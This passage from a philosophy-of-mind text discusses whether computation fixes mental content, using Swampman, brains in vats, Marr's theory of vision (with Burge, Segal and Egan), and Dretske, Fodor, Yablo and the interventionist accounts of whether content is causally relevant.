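Whether Swampman's states could acquire contents over time depends on which kind of history content requires. Millikan distinguishes a person's own dealings with the world from the evolutionary history of their species. She thinks reference needs both, since evolution settles how an individual's learning fixes what their thoughts are about. Swampman could acquire a personal history but never an evolutionary one. Teleosemanticists who think learning or changes in neural connections can create functions by themselves can allow his states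 to acquire contents. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) argues that they would do so even on a theory that makes content depend on history. Lalor requires a causal explanation of why a structure persists, of a kind that gives the structure a function. For example, a brain state that persists because it keeps leading Swampman to water when he is thirsty might meet this requirement fairly soon.

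All of these views have an odd consequence for computation. Suppose the lightning had missed Davidson and he had gone on to live exactly the months that Swampman lives. Their brains would go through the same computations day by day. Yet Davidson would have beliefs throughout, while Swampman would begin with none and gradually acquire them, without anything in the computation marking the change.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

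The brain in a vat has surroundings and a past, but not normal ones. In the usual story, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank of fluid and connects its nerves to a computer, which sends it the signals it would have received from a body. Putnam (1981) made the case more extreme by supposing that the brains had always been in the vat and that the machinery had come about by chance, so nobody outside could have passed on any words to them. He asked whether such a brain could think that it was a brain in a vat.

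His argument depends on the idea that resemblance isn't enough for reference. If a monkey hitting typewriter keys happens to type out *Hamlet*, the monkey hasn't referred to the prince. The argument then goes like this:

1. A word refers to vats only if its use has the right kind of causal connection with vats, either directly or through other people or other words.
2. The brain uses "vat" in response to signals that give it the experience of seeing vats. These signals come from the computer's program, and real vats don't figure in them.
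3. So the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to vats. It refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever in the program produces those experiences.
4. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is therefore not that it is a brain in a real vat. At most it is that it is in one of the vats that the program presents to it, and that is false.

The brain depends on a real vat to stay alive, but it also depends on that vat when it uses "tree" or "Tuesday", so this connection can't explain why "vat" in particular should refer to vats.

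Putnam used the argument against scepticism. If we aren't brains in a vat, "I am a brain in a vat" is false when we say it, and by step 4 it is also false if we are. Critics objected that this shows only that the sentence is false, whereas a sceptic wants to know whether we are in a vat. To close this gap, Anthony Brueckner added the premise that my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if I am not a brain in a vat. Step 3 is enough for the question of what computation fixes, because an ordinary brain and its envatted duplicate could run the same computation, but only the ordinary brain would be able to think about vats.

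The argument doesn't apply to a brain that was in a skull until last night. Its owner learned "vat" from real vats and from people who talked about them, and the word doesn't stop referring to vats overnight, any more than "water" changes its reference overnight for Boghossian's traveller to Twin Earth. So if the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is right. A brain that has always been in a vat and one put there last night could therefore run the same computation at the same moment and differ in whether they are right about where they are.

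### Mostly false beliefs or mostly true ones

A lifelong brain in a vat may have mostly true beliefs if its words refer to things in the program that produces its experiences. It may be right that it has hands, for example, because its word "hands" would refer to something in the program. Chalmers defends this view in an essay on the film *The Matrix*, in which a computer feeds people the experience of an ordinary life. If physicists found that computation underlies all physical processes, we would conclude that tables are ultimately made of bits, not that there are no tables. Chalmers thinks that someone who has always lived in a simulation is in much the same position. Their belief that there is a table in front of them is true because the table is a pattern in the computer. He doesn't extend this to someone who entered the simulation recently, whose beliefs about their present surroundings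 would be largely false.

On this view, if the symbols in Winograd's block-moving program were about anything, they might have been about the simulated blocks, and they would then have represented those blocks correctly.

Chalmers's conclusion is harder to accept if we are thinking of ordinary tables, because someone outside the vat can see that there is no table in the room. But the brain never had a word for the tables in that room, so it isn't wrong about them. Its beliefs differ from ours in what they are about, much as Twin Oscar's do, but the difference extends to all of them.

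The table compares the cases, following the view that a thinker's own causal history settles what it thinks about.

| Thinker | Has evolved ancestors | Past contact with ordinary things | Present signals come from | What its thoughts are about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | Ordinary things | Ordinary things |
| Swampman on the first day | No | No | Ordinary things | Nothing |
| Brain raised in a vat | Yes | No | The computer | Things in the program |
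| Brain envatted last night | Yes | Yes | The computer | Ordinary things |

Swampman on his first day is surrounded by the things people ordinarily think about, but he has no thoughts because he has not had a long, regular relationship with any source of signals. The brain raised in a vat has had such a relationship, so it has thoughts, but they are about something other than those things, which it has never touched.

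The last column would differ under other theories. Putnam's brains, unlike the one in the table, exist by chance, so a teleosemanticist who insists on evolved functions would have to say that they, like Swampman, think about nothing. Davidson might say the same of any brain alone in its vat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in other work that a creature can think only if it interacts with a second creature and with surroundings they share.

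### What a defender of computation can say

Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind can accept what Putnam says about the vat. The envatted brain has beliefs, and its surroundings help determine which ones, as they do for Oscar. Chalmers's exception for properties that depend on the environment allows two brains that run the same computation to have different beliefs.

Swampman is a more serious problem. He runs the same computation as Davidson, so if he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, running that computation isn't enough to have them. Extending the exception to cover him would leave conscious experience as the only thing computation guarantees.

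The defender could instead argue that Swampman's states have some contents from the start. He uses "and" in reasoning the same way Davidson did, and on Chalmers's theory his thoughts already have narrow contents with truth conditions. This reply depends on the case for narrow content, which is disputed.

Another option is to weaken the thesis to say that a computation suffices for a mind unless it came about by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, not because anyone copied him. A deliberate copy of Davidson's causal topology would have its structure because of what that structure did in him, so perhaps it could inherit his functions. It is less clear that functions given by a designer would help, because teleosemantics is supposed to explain how anything comes to be about something, and a designer's intentions are already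 about things. The weaker thesis would cover most systems anyone is likely to build, but it gives up the claim that computation alone is enough.

The defender might also accept that Swampman has no determinate contents and argue that he has a mind anyway. Indeterminate contents don't rule out a mind. Dennett and Papineau are both willing to leave it unsettled whether the frog's signal means an insect or a small, dark, moving thing. Either way, the signal concerns something in front of the frog, and it can be wrong. Millikan makes the more radical claim that nothing about Swampman limits what his states refer to. If she is right, his states could equally well be about anything, so they aren't beliefs.

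If Chalmers is right that causal topology fixes conscious experience, Swampman feels pain and sees red just as Davidson did, and it would be strange to say that something in pain has no mind. But if Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that is a state with content. Dretske avoids this result by denying that Swampman is conscious, since he thinks experience depends on content. A teleosemanticist's other option is to say that it does seem to Swampman that he sees red, but that this seeming isn't true or false in the usual sense. Swampman could then never be mistaken about how things seem to him, whereas many philosophers think people can be.

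## Marr's theory of vision: whether a computational science needs the environment

The arguments about the imaginary cases of Oscar, Bert and Swampman depend on how we apply ordinary words such as "belief". Stephen Stich thought that a scientific psychology shouldn't depend on such judgments. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) he defended a principle of psychological autonomy. Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* states it as the claim that every property relevant to explaining an agent psychologically supervenes on the agent's current, internal physical properties. Physical duplicates share all of these internal properties, so the principle implies that psychologists should treat them as the same, whatever their environment or history.

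Stich argued for the principle by imagining that someone builds an exact physical replica of him and puts it in his place overnight. The next day the replica would do what Stich would have done, so a property that Stich has and the replica lacks can't help psychologists explain behaviour. Stich had to describe behaviour carefully, since the replica doesn't own his car and so can't sell it. But it can go through the same motions, and Stich thought psychology should explain those. He concluded that a mature science of the mind would have no use for states identified by their contents.

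Tyler Burge replied in "Individualism and Psychology" (1986) that we should look at how successful psychologists identify mental states before telling them how they should do it. Francescotti calls this good advice. Burge examined David Marr's theory of vision, which is explicitly computational, and took it to violate Stich's principle. *Individualism and the Cognitive Sciences* argues the same for three pieces of work in cognitive psychology, including Marr's.

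### From images to surfaces

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, held that nobody completely understands an information-processing device without understanding it at three levels. His example is a cash register.

- The computational theory covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. Addition is the right operation because of what we expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods doesn't affect the total and that returning an item cancels its price. Together with two similar conditions, these define addition.
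- The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does it, such as using Arabic numerals and carrying a digit when a column exceeds nine.
- The level of hardware covers what carries out the algorithm, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil.

Marr's "computational theory" is therefore more abstract than a computation in Chalmers's sense, which is closer to an algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio replaced their algorithm for depth perception because experiments on human vision counted against it, but kept the same computational theory.

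Seeing begins with an array of light intensities, I(x, y), one for each point of the image. Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed that the visual system finds sharp changes in intensity by computing ∇²G * I. G is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which blurs the image by averaging each intensity with its neighbours and so removes detail much finer than the curve's width, σ. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, so it measures how fast the slope of the intensity is changing. The asterisk means applying the filter at every point of the image. The two operations combine into one filter, whose value depends only on the distance r from its centre:

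∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

A row of intensities that jumps from dark to light, such as 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, shows why this helps. If we ignore the blur, the second derivative at each number is roughly the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the number itself. That gives 40 at the last 10, −40 at the first 50, and 0 elsewhere. The output changes from positive to negative where the intensity jumps, and Marr calls this point a zero-crossing. Filters with a large σ pick up blurry changes, such as the borders of soft shadows, and filters with a small σ pick up fine detail. Marr thought certain cells in the retina carry the output of these filters, and recordings from such cells matched his predictions well.

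At this point Marr says of the zero-crossings, "We have no right to call these edges". A zero-crossing is a fact about the image, and the word "edge" suggests something in the world. To get from one to the other, he assumes that the things in the world that cause intensity changes (shadows, creases, scratches, object boundaries) are localised in space and not spread out like ripples. If so, when filters of several neighbouring sizes all produce a zero-crossing in the same place and at the same orientation, a single physical phenomenon probably caused them all. With this rule the system can build what Marr calls the raw primal sketch, a description of edges, bars and blobs.

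Depth perception depends even more on assumptions of this kind. Our two eyes see an object from slightly different positions, and the discrepancy between its places in the two images, its disparity, indicates how far away it is. The hard part is deciding which mark in one image goes with which mark in the other. If each eye sees a row of four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairings, of which four are correct, and nothing in the images alone rules out the other twelve. Marr and Poggio appealed to two facts about matter. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth, because matter holds together in objects. This gives three rules for pairing marks:

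1. Two marks can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both.
2. Each mark matches at most one mark in the other image, with rare exceptions.
3. Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere.

Marr argues that these rules are enough using the example of a white surface with black dots. If dots cover a tenth of each image, then about a tenth of the positions match when we line up the images at the correct disparity, because every dot meets its partner. At a wrong disparity, dots meet only by chance, at about one position in a hundred. Over a large enough area, the correct alignment has clearly more matches, provided that disparity changes slowly.

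This works only if the rules are true of the world. Marr criticised an earlier algorithm because it allowed only one surface in any direction from the viewer, but someone who looks into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom.

### Burge's cracks and shadows

Burge thought these assumptions settled the dispute with Stich. Marr set out to explain how we get information about real things from images of them, and he described visual states by what they represent, such as the depth and orientation of surfaces. According to Burge, what such a state represents depends on what normally causes it in the environment where the visual system developed. So under Marr's theory, two duplicates would be in different visual states if those states had different normal causes.

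In Burge's example, a man's visual system regularly responds to small, thin shadows on gently curved surfaces, though they don't matter for his survival. Very occasionally he mistakes a shallow crack of the same size for a shadow. His duplicate lives where there are no such shadows to be seen, and where the laws of optics differ so that cracks produce the same patterns on his retinas as shadows produce on the man's. The same states occur in both visual systems, but the duplicate's have always tracked cracks. Burge holds that the man's state represents a shadow and the duplicate's represents a crack, so when both look at a crack, only the duplicate sees it correctly.

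One argument against this conclusion is that only what is inside a person can cause their behaviour, so science must classify states by what is inside. Burge answered that scientists often classify things by how they relate to their surroundings, even when the causes they study are local. Biologists identify hearts by their function, and we can imagine a structurally identical organ that pumps waste in some other animal. It would contract in the same way, from the same local causes, but biologists wouldn't call it a heart.

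The heart analogy refutes the idea that a respectable science must ignore surroundings, but it gives less support to Burge's view of vision. A heart's surroundings are the rest of the body, so two duplicate people who both grew up normally both have hearts. Biologists can also study the two organs as pumps, and for that purpose they would count them as the same. The analogy can't settle how Marr classified visual states, because that is a question about his theory.

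*Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* calls Burge's account of how Marr uses these assumptions "misleadingly incomplete". An assumption about the environment can be part of a theory without helping to determine what kind of state a state is. According to *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan 1992), the mechanism incorporates the assumption only in the sense that it will recover information about the environment if the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist where matter was not cohesive and surfaces were not smooth, though an animal that relied on it there probably wouldn't survive long.

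### One category for cracks and shadows

Gabriel Segal, who thinks that the two Oscars share a concept covering both H₂O and XYZ, gives a similar answer here. In "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989) he argued that the man and his duplicate have the same visual representation, and that it represents "crackdows", a category that includes both thin shadows and thin cracks. Neither man's visual system distinguishes shadows from cracks, and neither man reacts differently to them, so we have no reason to say that one man sees shadows and the other sees cracks. On this reading the man makes no mistake when he occasionally looks at a crack, because he sees it as a crackdow, and it is one.

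Marr's account of the raw primal sketch supports Segal. On this account, coinciding zero-crossings from several filters indicate a change in reflectance, illumination, depth or surface orientation, but not which one. A shadow is a change in illumination and a crack is a change in depth. So at this stage of processing, a representation of an edge covers both by design, and Burge's example fits it poorly.

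The example works better at a later stage of Marr's theory, the 2½-D sketch, which represents the depth and orientation of the surfaces that the viewer can see. A crack is a dip in a surface and a shadow is not, so a state that represents a dip is right about the crack and wrong about the shadow. If Segal said that this state too represents something that cracks and shadows have in common, he would leave out what Marr wanted to explain, which is how we see depth.

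Another problem for Segal's strategy is that a category broad enough to cover both cracks and shadows isn't automatically narrow in the technical sense, because some other duplicate's states may have tracked neither. Egan imagines that a random mutation produces a visual system like ours in a radically different world, where its states correlate with different features of the surroundings, or with none in particular. Segal could widen the category again to include those features, but eventually all the cases would share only the pattern in the image. According to Egan, Segal did conclude that Marr's "edge" has narrow content, reasoning that edges reliably correlate with properties of the image. She sees no reason to accept this, since anything that correlates with a feature of the world also correlates with some feature of the image. Marr reserves descriptions in terms of the image for zero-crossings,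 because they don't yet indicate anything physical.

### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that Burge and Segal both wrongly assume that a state in a computational theory couldn't be the state it is without its content. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, she had already accused Burge of misreading Marr. She holds that the theory proper is a mathematical description that applies equally to duplicates, and that contents belong to an interpretation we add to explain something. On this view, Burge's two men are in the same states, even though the contents of those states may differ.

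Her best evidence from Marr is his remark that, from an information-processing point of view, ∇²G adequately describes what the retina does, although the retina also does other things, such as converting light into nerve signals. The formula refers to intensities and rates of change, not to shadows, cracks or surfaces.

*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) adapts an example that Martin Davies had used to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a component of one creature's visual system, the visex, computes depth from the disparity between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, the audex, computes a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, nothing would change in either creature's behaviour or in anything else going on in its head. Egan concludes that they are the same device, which computes one mathematical function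 and represents depth in the visual system and sound in the auditory system. She thinks there are probably real cases, because Marr's initial filter only smooths a curve and finds where it changes, which could be useful to any sense.

The example is a problem for broad categories, since it is hard to think of a useful one that covers both the depth of a scene and a property of sounds. But Segal doesn't need such a category. He is committed only to the claim that whole people who are duplicates share their contents, and a creature with a visex differs internally from one with an audex. Egan grants that someone who ignores the outside world could still distinguish the two devices by the parts of the brain around them. So the example shows that a component's computation doesn't fix what its states are about, but it leaves open Burge's question of whether the whole system's computation does.

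Egan thinks the interpretation helps to explain vision. We want to explain how people see depth, and a mathematical function doesn't do this until we add that its output varies with depth in normal surroundings. If light travelled along bent paths, the visex would still compute the same function but would no longer compute depth. The contents we assign depend on what we need to explain. Egan points out that Marr describes the 2½-D sketch as representing the orientation of surfaces, an edge as representing any of several physical changes, and a zero-crossing as representing only a discontinuity in the image. The first two contents are wide. Marr uses the third, which duplicates would share, only where he can find no feature of the environment that reliably correlates with the state.

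Egan describes well how Marr assigns contents, but her account of the theory proper is less faithful to him. His computational theory includes both what a device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. In 1992 she identified Marr's top level with the formal specification of the function, which covers only the "what". For depth perception, the "why" is an argument from the smoothness of surfaces and the fact that a point occupies only one place at a time. Marr thought rival researchers had gone wrong by leaving this argument out, and he considered the inference from images to the world the heart of the theory of vision. Egan also claimed in the 1992 paper that Marr left edges and bars uninterpreted. However, his warning against physical interpretation was about zero-crossings, and he valued the raw primal sketch because its elements were likely to correspond to something physical.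 The 1999 paper drops this claim about edges and bars.

In later work, including the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan keeps the basic division but puts more into the theory proper. Besides the mathematical function, the algorithm and the structures it operates on, the theory includes an ecological component, made up of facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function allows an animal to see. Contents such as "edge" and "depth" remain in what she calls the intentional gloss. She also says that the states have mathematical content essentially, so the filter's inputs and outputs stand for numbers in every environment. This version accommodates Marr's "why" without making a state's identity depend on the environment.

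This view also gives computation a definite but limited role. A copy of the man's visual system would have the same mathematical content, so in that sense Burge's duplicates represent the same thing. But that content is about numbers, which aren't what either man sees. What they see depends on their surroundings, as it does on Chalmers's restricted thesis. Burge could still insist that computation is wide, so that the two men run different computations. Marr's practice doesn't settle this, because he moves freely between mathematical descriptions and descriptions in terms of surfaces.

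Schweizer goes further than Egan and calls content "at most a convenient meta-level gloss" that plays no role in cognitive processing. Egan agrees that the processes don't respond to content, but she thinks that without it we couldn't say why they amount to vision. Unlike Schweizer's view, hers seems to imply that animals didn't see edges before anyone had a theory of vision, because it makes content depend on what theorists want to explain. Egan can reply that animals' visual states already varied with edges in their surroundings, and that our interests only select which of these correlations to mention. But the more her account relies on these correlations, the closer she comes to Burge, for whom the normal connection between a state and a feature of the environment makes the state a perception of that feature.

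## Dretske's vending machine: whether content makes a causal difference

Burge and Egan disagree about whether content belongs to the theory of vision or to an interpretation we add to it. Either way, we normally assume that what people's beliefs are about affects what they do. In an example from PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation*, you put a bucket over a fire partly because you believe the water in it is frozen. The belief has this effect because of its content. If you had believed the water was steaming hot, you would have left the bucket alone.

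Fred Dretske's comparison of beliefs to coins casts doubt on this assumption. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight but not to its value, even though the value is why people use coins and build machines to accept them. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight will buy a chocolate bar, while a foreign coin worth twice as much may not. If beliefs are like coins, what a belief is about has no more effect on a person's behaviour than a coin's value has on the machine. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also describes a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass would have shattered even if her words had meant something else or nothing at all.

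### The argument from local causes

Suppose Oscar is thirsty, sees a glass of water on the table and reaches for it. The argument that the content of his desire does no causal work goes like this:

1. Events in Oscar's brain, nerves and muscles move his hand, and each of them depends only on the physical conditions there and then.
2. What Oscar's desire is about depends partly on things outside his body, such as the liquid in the lakes where he grew up.
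3. So the same events could have happened in Oscar's body if his desire had been about something else.
4. A property does causal work only if the events that produce the effect depend on it.
5. So the fact that Oscar's desire is about water does no causal work in moving his hand.

Stich's argument about a replica uses similar premises to reach a conclusion about what psychologists should study. Schweizer gives a version for computation, arguing that once a physical mechanism carries out the formal rules, its physical properties are responsible for everything it does. If content seems to influence behaviour, he concludes, the system must have encoded it in the form of its symbols. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that wide content can make a causal difference in a classical computer model of the mind, though she says most philosophers who write about the problem agree that it can't.

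The argument doesn't affect narrow content, because step 2 is false of it. But anyone who thinks that ordinary desires have wide contents has to find a mistake somewhere. It helps to look at what would have happened if things had been different:

| What we change | What Oscar wants | His brain state | Does he reach for the glass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Water | As it is | Yes |
| He has just had a long drink | Nothing to drink | Different | No |
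| Other neurons do the same job | Water | Slightly different | Yes |
| He grew up on Twin Earth | XYZ | As it is | Yes |

If Oscar had grown up on Twin Earth, he would want something other than water, and his hand would move anyway. This supports the argument that the content of his desire makes no causal difference. But if he had just had a long drink, he wouldn't want water and his hand wouldn't move, which seems to count against the argument. A critic will point out that the drink also changes his brain, so the brain could account for the whole difference.

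### Fodor's particles

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that scientists classify things by their causal powers, or what they can bring about, and that a mental state's causal powers depend only on the thinker's physical makeup. He concluded that psychologists should classify Oscar's and Twin Oscar's states together. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Egan quotes his warning that "if mind/brain supervenience goes, the intelligibility of mental causation goes with it". She rejects both the warning and the claim that all sciences classify things by their causal powers, although she thinks psychologists will probably end up treating physical duplicates alike.

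Fodor thought that a difference in wide content without any difference in the brain makes no causal difference, and he invented two kinds of particle to illustrate this. Every particle in the universe is an H-particle when a certain dime of his is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime changes every particle's kind but doesn't affect how any particle moves, so physicists can ignore the distinction. Fodor accepted that some relations do matter causally. An object is a planet only if it stands in a certain relation to a star, and that relation affects the object's path and what it might collide with.

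One could object that the twins' states do have different effects. When Oscar asks for water, someone brings him H₂O, and when Twin Oscar does the same at home, someone brings him XYZ. Fodor replied that we have to compare causal powers across contexts. If I can lift my chair and you can't lift yours because it's nailed to the floor, it doesn't follow that I'm stronger. Similarly, if Twin Oscar asked for "water" at Oscar's table, he would get H₂O. Mahdavi and Zakeri, in *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism*, conclude that this test is sound.

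But the test doesn't remove every difference. If the twins sit at the same table, we can still say that Oscar is trying to get water and that Twin Oscar, who has only just arrived, is trying to get XYZ. In "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991), Fodor allowed that we can describe the twins' behaviour differently, but he thought the difference in what they want could be a difference in causal powers only if its connection to the difference in behaviour didn't simply follow from the concepts involved. For example, it is a conceptual truth that if a man has a sister, his sons are nephews, but having a sister isn't a power to turn boys into nephews. It is also a conceptual truth that someone who acts on a desire for water is trying to get water. So the difference between the twins' attempts doesn't show that their desires have different causal powers.

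This is a good argument about the difference between wanting water and wanting XYZ. It is weaker against the claim that Oscar reached because he wanted water, if the alternative is that he wanted nothing to drink. It isn't a conceptual truth that people who want water move their hands, because that also depends on whether their nerves work and what else they want. Fodor may have found one difference in content that has no causal effect, but step 5 is the broader claim that content never makes a causal difference.

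### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can help explain an event without itself producing it. In "Program Explanation" (1990) they discuss a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack. The water's temperature didn't start the crack itself, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would. They say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that the right kind of electrical events occur without being one of them.

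On this account, Oscar's desire for water programs for his reaching. Given what else he believes and wants, the desire ensures that he is in some brain state or other that moves his hand towards the glass. The relevant counterfactual, that other neurons would also have moved his hand if they had carried the desire, seems true. And if he had just had a long drink and so hadn't wanted water, he wouldn't have reached.

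Twin Oscar isn't a problem for this account, because his desire for XYZ programs for the same movement, just as another hot liquid could have cracked the flask. The account also doesn't make every relation explanatory. Being an H-particle doesn't program for anything, because it doesn't ensure that the particle has any property that would move it one way or another.

However, a coin's value programs for the chocolate bar in the same way. Given how mints and manufacturers work, a coin worth a pound will have some size and weight that British vending machines accept. If the mint had chosen a different size, the manufacturers would have built their machines to fit, and a pound would still have bought the chocolate. Jackson and Pettit therefore accept Dretske's comparison but deny that it is so damaging. Oscar's desire can explain his reaching even if, strictly speaking, something else causes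 it.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, argues that mental states can be causes and not just explanations. He thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes everything the effect needed and nothing more. The best-known illustration, which also appears in *Proportionality* (2021), is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others, and is shown a scarlet one. Yablo thinks it is better to say that the target's being red caused her to peck than that its being scarlet did, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

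Yablo makes this precise by saying that one possible cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must not be screened off by any of its parts, and it must screen off whatever it is part of. In Yablo's special sense of "part", drinking the hemlock is part of guzzling it, because guzzling is a way of drinking, and being red is likewise part of being scarlet.

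This helps against the objection that the brain state alone causes the behavior. Oscar would still have reached if his desire had occurred without these particular neurons firing, so his exact brain state includes more detail than the effect required, just as scarlet does. But the same reasoning seems to count against wide content, because Oscar would also have reached if his inner state had occurred without being about water, as Twin Oscar shows.

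Yablo answers that, under proportionality, only a cause's own parts can disqualify it. He distinguishes thick intentional states, which include a specific inner state as a part, from thin ones, which don't. Wanting water is thin because people can want it while thinking of it as what comes out of the tap, what fills the lake, or what the doctor told them to drink, so no particular inner state is part of the desire. If wanting water required thinking of it exactly as Oscar does, the desire would be thick and the objection might succeed. Similarly, Yablo says he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, and there are so many ways of thinking that one is in Paris that no inner description would pick them out.

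To disqualify the thin desire, a critic needs a stronger principle, on which a cause must screen off every rival and no rival may screen it off. Yablo calls this superproportionality and thinks it would leave us with almost no causes. Suppose each candidate has an even chance of screening off any other, and these chances are independent. A candidate then has a one in four chance of surviving a comparison with one rival, since it must screen off the rival and not be screened off in return. With four candidates, each has a 1/64 chance of surviving all three comparisons. At most one can survive, so the chance that any does is 4/64, or about 6%.

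The thin desire passes Yablo's test only if Oscar would still have reached had he wanted water through a different inner state. Usually he would have, but there are exceptions. Suppose that, like Bert with "arthrite", he doesn't realise that the French word "eau" means water. If he wants water and thinks that the glass contains what he calls "eau", he believes that the glass contains water but doesn't reach for it. Yablo can say that this is a remote possibility for the actual Oscar, but it shows that thin attitudes don't always produce the behaviour we expect.

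The proportionality requirement is controversial. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* treats it as a defect in theories of causation and advises defenders of mental causation to look elsewhere. If half a glass of poison is enough to kill someone, a strict version of the requirement implies that drinking a whole glass didn't cause the death, though most of us would say it did.

Yablo's approach works better if we ask why Oscar gets a drink instead of why his hand moves. If Yablo wins a prize on a game show, the reason may be that his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. The particular beliefs matter less, since he would also have won by answering different questions correctly. In the same way, Oscar gets his drink because he is right about where the glass is. If it had been a foot to the left, his brain state and arm movement would have been different, but he would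 still have got the drink. No single inner state explains this, because being right about the glass is a relation between Oscar and the table. But Twin Oscar is just as right about where his own glass is. The example shows that a relation to present surroundings can matter, but not that it matters whether a desire is about H₂O or XYZ.

### What triggers a movement and what wired the system

When the temperature in a house falls below 68°F, the thermostat turns on the furnace. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause. But the fall doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the furnace rather than the washing machine. Someone wired it that way, and Dretske calls this the structuring cause.

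According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske regards behaviour as a process in which an inner state causes a movement, and he thinks wide content helps explain how the state came to cause that movement. Suppose that when Oscar was a baby, one of his brain states usually occurred when there was water in front of him. When he was in that state and reached for things, he got a drink, and the reward strengthened the connection between the state and the movement. Today the sight of a glass triggers the state, which moves his hand. What the state indicated when he was learning explains why it moves his hand rather than making him sneeze.

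This account relies on counterfactuals about Oscar's childhood. It seems true that if the state had usually occurred when there was petrol in front of him, reaching wouldn't have brought a drink and the connection wouldn't have formed. But if the state had usually occurred when there was XYZ in front of him, the connection would still have formed, as it did in Twin Oscar. So even in explaining how Oscar learned, it matters that the liquid was drinkable, but not that it was H₂O. Dretske can reply that water is still what rewarded Oscar, and that something can be a cause even if something else could have had the same effect.

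The same distinction applies to the vending machine. A coin's value doesn't move the mechanism, but it explains why a manufacturer built one that responds to coins of that size. If the mint withdrew the coin, the machine would go on accepting it until someone changed the machine. An important difference is that a coin's value affects the machine's design because the manufacturer knows what the coin is worth, whereas a child can learn to reach for water without anyone knowing what is going on in the child's brain.

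It is harder to say that *content* explains the wiring. A series of drinks on particular occasions strengthened the connection in Oscar's brain. The general fact that his state indicated water sums up those occasions, and a critic could argue that it had no further effect. Egan, who treats content as a gloss, argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the external facts that determine how a device reacts are ordinary causal facts, not facts about what represents what. If she is right, Dretske has explained the wiring by Oscar's dealings with water, and calling the state a representation of water adds nothing to the explanation.

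Some philosophers think Dretske conceded too much at the start. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses Dretske's example of a brick from Hoboken. We would ordinarily say that where a brick came from makes no difference to whether it breaks a window. Lalor thinks it is a mistake to reason about content this way. He denies that the causal powers of intentional states must supervene on the thinker's local microstructure, and that we should worry just because a state could have had the same effects without its content.

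### Changing the content and watching the hand

Whether that counterfactual should worry us depends on what causation is. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, divides recent accounts into two main groups. Causal process theories require a suitable physical process connecting a cause to its effect, while difference-making theories require a cause to make a difference to its effect compared with some alternative. On Woodward's own theory, which is of the second kind, X causes Y roughly if we could change Y by an intervention on X that doesn't also affect Y by some other route.

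Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, uses an interventionist theory of causation to answer the worry that content makes no causal difference in a computing system. Suppose we persuade Oscar that the glass contains vinegar. He leaves it on the table, so changing the content of his belief changes what he does. If he had instead grown up on Twin Earth, his beliefs and desires would have been about XYZ rather than water, but he would still have reached for the glass. Interventionism requires only that some change in content would change his behavior, just as a dial can control whether a heater is on even if turning it from 5 to 6 has no effect.

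But telling Oscar about the vinegar changes his brain as well as the content of his belief. If the brain state affects the movement separately, the test doesn't show that content made the difference. Interventionists can reply that when we test whether a property has effects, we shouldn't try to hold fixed what it depends on. We can't change a gas's temperature while keeping its molecules moving as before, but we don't conclude that temperature has no effects.

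This reply works less well for wide content, because the twins' brains and movements are the same although the contents of their desires differ. Rescorla helps to some extent by rejecting the idea that digital computation just manipulates symbols by their form. If a mental symbol's meaning is part of what makes it that symbol, then Twin Oscar's computation uses a different symbol from Oscar's, and neither computation contains a meaningless symbol that could cause the behaviour instead. A critic can still say that the neurons cause the behaviour and leave no causal role for content. Rescorla could answer that the same argument would leave no causal role for formal symbols, which nobody who explains behaviour computationally would accept. But the two cases still differ, because on the usual view Oscar's neurons fix the form of his symbols without fixing what they are about.

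*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) adopts the interventionist view and treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, but notes that Gualtiero Piccinini, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi deny that it is causal. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) are willing to grant that computation is insensitive to content. They deny that this makes content causally irrelevant, because a single physical state can realise more than one formal computation.

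### Causes and explanations

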